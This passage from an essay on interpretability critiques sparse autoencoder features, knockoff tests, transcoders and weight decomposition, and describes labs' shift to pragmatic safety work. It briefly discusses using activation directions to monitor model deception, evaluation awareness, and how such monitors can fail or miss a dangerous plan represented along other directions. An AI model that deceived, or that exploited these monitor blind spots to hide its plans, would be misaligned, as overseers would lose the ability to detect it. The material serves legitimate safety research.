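With thousands of latents to choose from, some will match any label by chance. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, addressed this with knockoffs, a statistical method that creates an artificial twin for each latent, with the same pattern of correlations but no information of its own about the label. The method then trains a classifier on the latents and their twins, and keeps the latents that the classifier relies on much more than their twins. The classifier should rely on a useless latent more than its twin only half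 the time, so the number of twins it relies on much more than their latents estimates how many of the selected latents are false discoveries.

Enkhbayar tested whether the 512 most active latents of an autoencoder for Pythia-70M were related to whether film reviews were positive or negative. With a target of at most 10 per cent false discoveries, 129 latents (25.2 per cent) passed. The guarantee for that target assumes a correct model of the latents' distribution, but Enkhbayar used a Gaussian approximation, which is a poor match for values that are mostly zero.

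The test supports a narrower conclusion than the paper's description of the other 75 per cent as noise or spurious correlations, because a good latent for sport or grammar should fail a test for sentiment. Passing the test also doesn't show that a latent is a single feature. Suppose one latent measures sentiment plus topic and another measures topic alone. Subtracting the second from the first gives sentiment, so the classifier needs both, and the method can select a mixture along with a feature unrelated to sentiment.

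### Features of the data and features of the computation

All these tests compare a direction with text, so they cannot show whether the network uses the direction. The earlier example of blue squares and red circles showed this problem for a mixture, but it also arises when a computation requires several neurons.

Ten neurons might together approximate the function x². The next layer uses only the combination of the ten that gives x² and does not use the nine directions at right angles to it. Activations along those nine still depend on x, so their top examples will look orderly and a language model can describe them. A large layer might compute 80,000 such functions with 40,000 neurons by sharing neurons between functions. A search on the activations would then return many directions that seem meaningful but that the next layer never uses.

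Intervening on the activations exposes directions the model does not use, but it is less good at recognising directions that are only partly correct. A direction that overlaps a true feature by 0.8 will produce much of the expected effect, and an experimenter who does not know the true feature cannot tell what is missing.

Another reply, that a person mainly wants to know which concepts a model represents, would defend raw neurons equally well. If an autoencoder finds "red square" and "red circle" where the model uses "red", adding the effects of the two latents still gives the effect of red. But raw neurons also contain all the information in a form that someone could in principle recombine, and the purpose of a feature search is to find the right combinations.

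Sparsity can also favour the separate features. If an input contains three colours and three shapes in every combination, describing it takes six active latents when colour and shape are separate and nine when they are combined. But the network could use the combined features, so the sparser description is only a guess about its computation.

Some alternatives use more of the network. Transcoders learn to predict a layer's output from its input, and end-to-end autoencoders learn to preserve the model's final output. Neither fully solves the problem. For instance, if a layer only rotates its input, a transcoder will still pick up patterns in the data that are irrelevant to the layer's computation. Anthropic's Jacobian lens uses averaged gradients to read out the concepts at a middle layer. An October 2026 refinement, which mostly discards groups of activations with poor readouts, revealed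 intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably.

A more radical proposal is to decompose the network's weights instead of its activations. A program would try to split the weights into simple parts that each carry out one computation, without first choosing features. This addresses the objection directly, because the weights determine what the network computes. However, there are far more weights than activations, and researchers can't tell from the weights alone what the inputs mean. Even if they knew exactly how a network separates A from B, they could conclude little about its safety without also knowing what A and B are.

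### The case for useful directions

Many practical tasks do not require true features. For example, someone who wants to detect deception can measure a direction's rates of false alarms and missed cases. If both rates are low on realistic data, it may not matter whether the direction represents one feature or a mixture of several.

A mixture of features can work better than a single feature for monitoring or steering a model. Suppose two features each signal deception equally strongly, with independent noise of the same size. Adding their readings doubles the signal but increases the noise by a factor of only 1.41, so the sum detects deception more reliably than either feature alone. Similarly, when steering with small pushes, the most effective direction combines every feature that promotes the behaviour.

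*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith, Neel Nanda and six colleagues, December 2025) reports that Google DeepMind's interpretability team has moved away from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer networks. The team now works directly on safety problems and measures progress by experiment. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda cites Anthropic's work on evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, as an influential example of this approach.

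Anthropic has made a similar change. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that the team used to aim mainly to explain networks fully in terms of interpretable components. Over the past year, it has turned towards research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, which makes it more urgent to monitor their internal activations. Another is that the team needs to investigate why models have misbehaved. These reasons explain why a laboratory would want results soon, but do not show that networks lack true features or that mixtures are safe to use.

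The main weakness of the practical approach is that measured error rates apply only to data like the test data. A direction that mixes deception and fiction may work well on business emails but raise many false alarms when users start writing novels. Broader testing can reduce this risk without finding the true features. Claims that something is absent, such as that a model no longer represents a dangerous plan, are much harder to test. A direction that detects the plan does not support such a claim, because the model may also represent the plan along other directions.

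### Which checks expose which mixtures

| Type of mixture | Checks it can pass | Check that can expose it |
|---|---|---|
| A strong feature and a weaker one | A description based on the top passages | Detection over the whole range of readings |
| Many unrelated features | Top passages from one data set | Top passages from several data sets |
| Features that often occur together | A description that names the combination | Texts that contain one feature without the other |
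| A cue word and an abstract property | A contrast between texts with and without the property | Inserting the cue alone, then paraphrasing without it |
| The target concept and an unrelated one | Knockoffs | Texts that vary the unrelated concept alone |
| A specific feature and a general one it always implies | Any test of when the direction fires | Removing the general part and repeating the intervention |
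| Features that always fire together | Any test on text | Interventions along each direction separately |
| A direction the model ignores and one that is normally inactive | Patching | Removing the ignored part and patching again |

The checks in the last three rows require candidates for the separate features in a mixture, and a description of the mixture may not provide them. Retraining an autoencoder from another seed or measuring the exponent can also give evidence that a direction is not a true feature, but some mixtures pass both checks.
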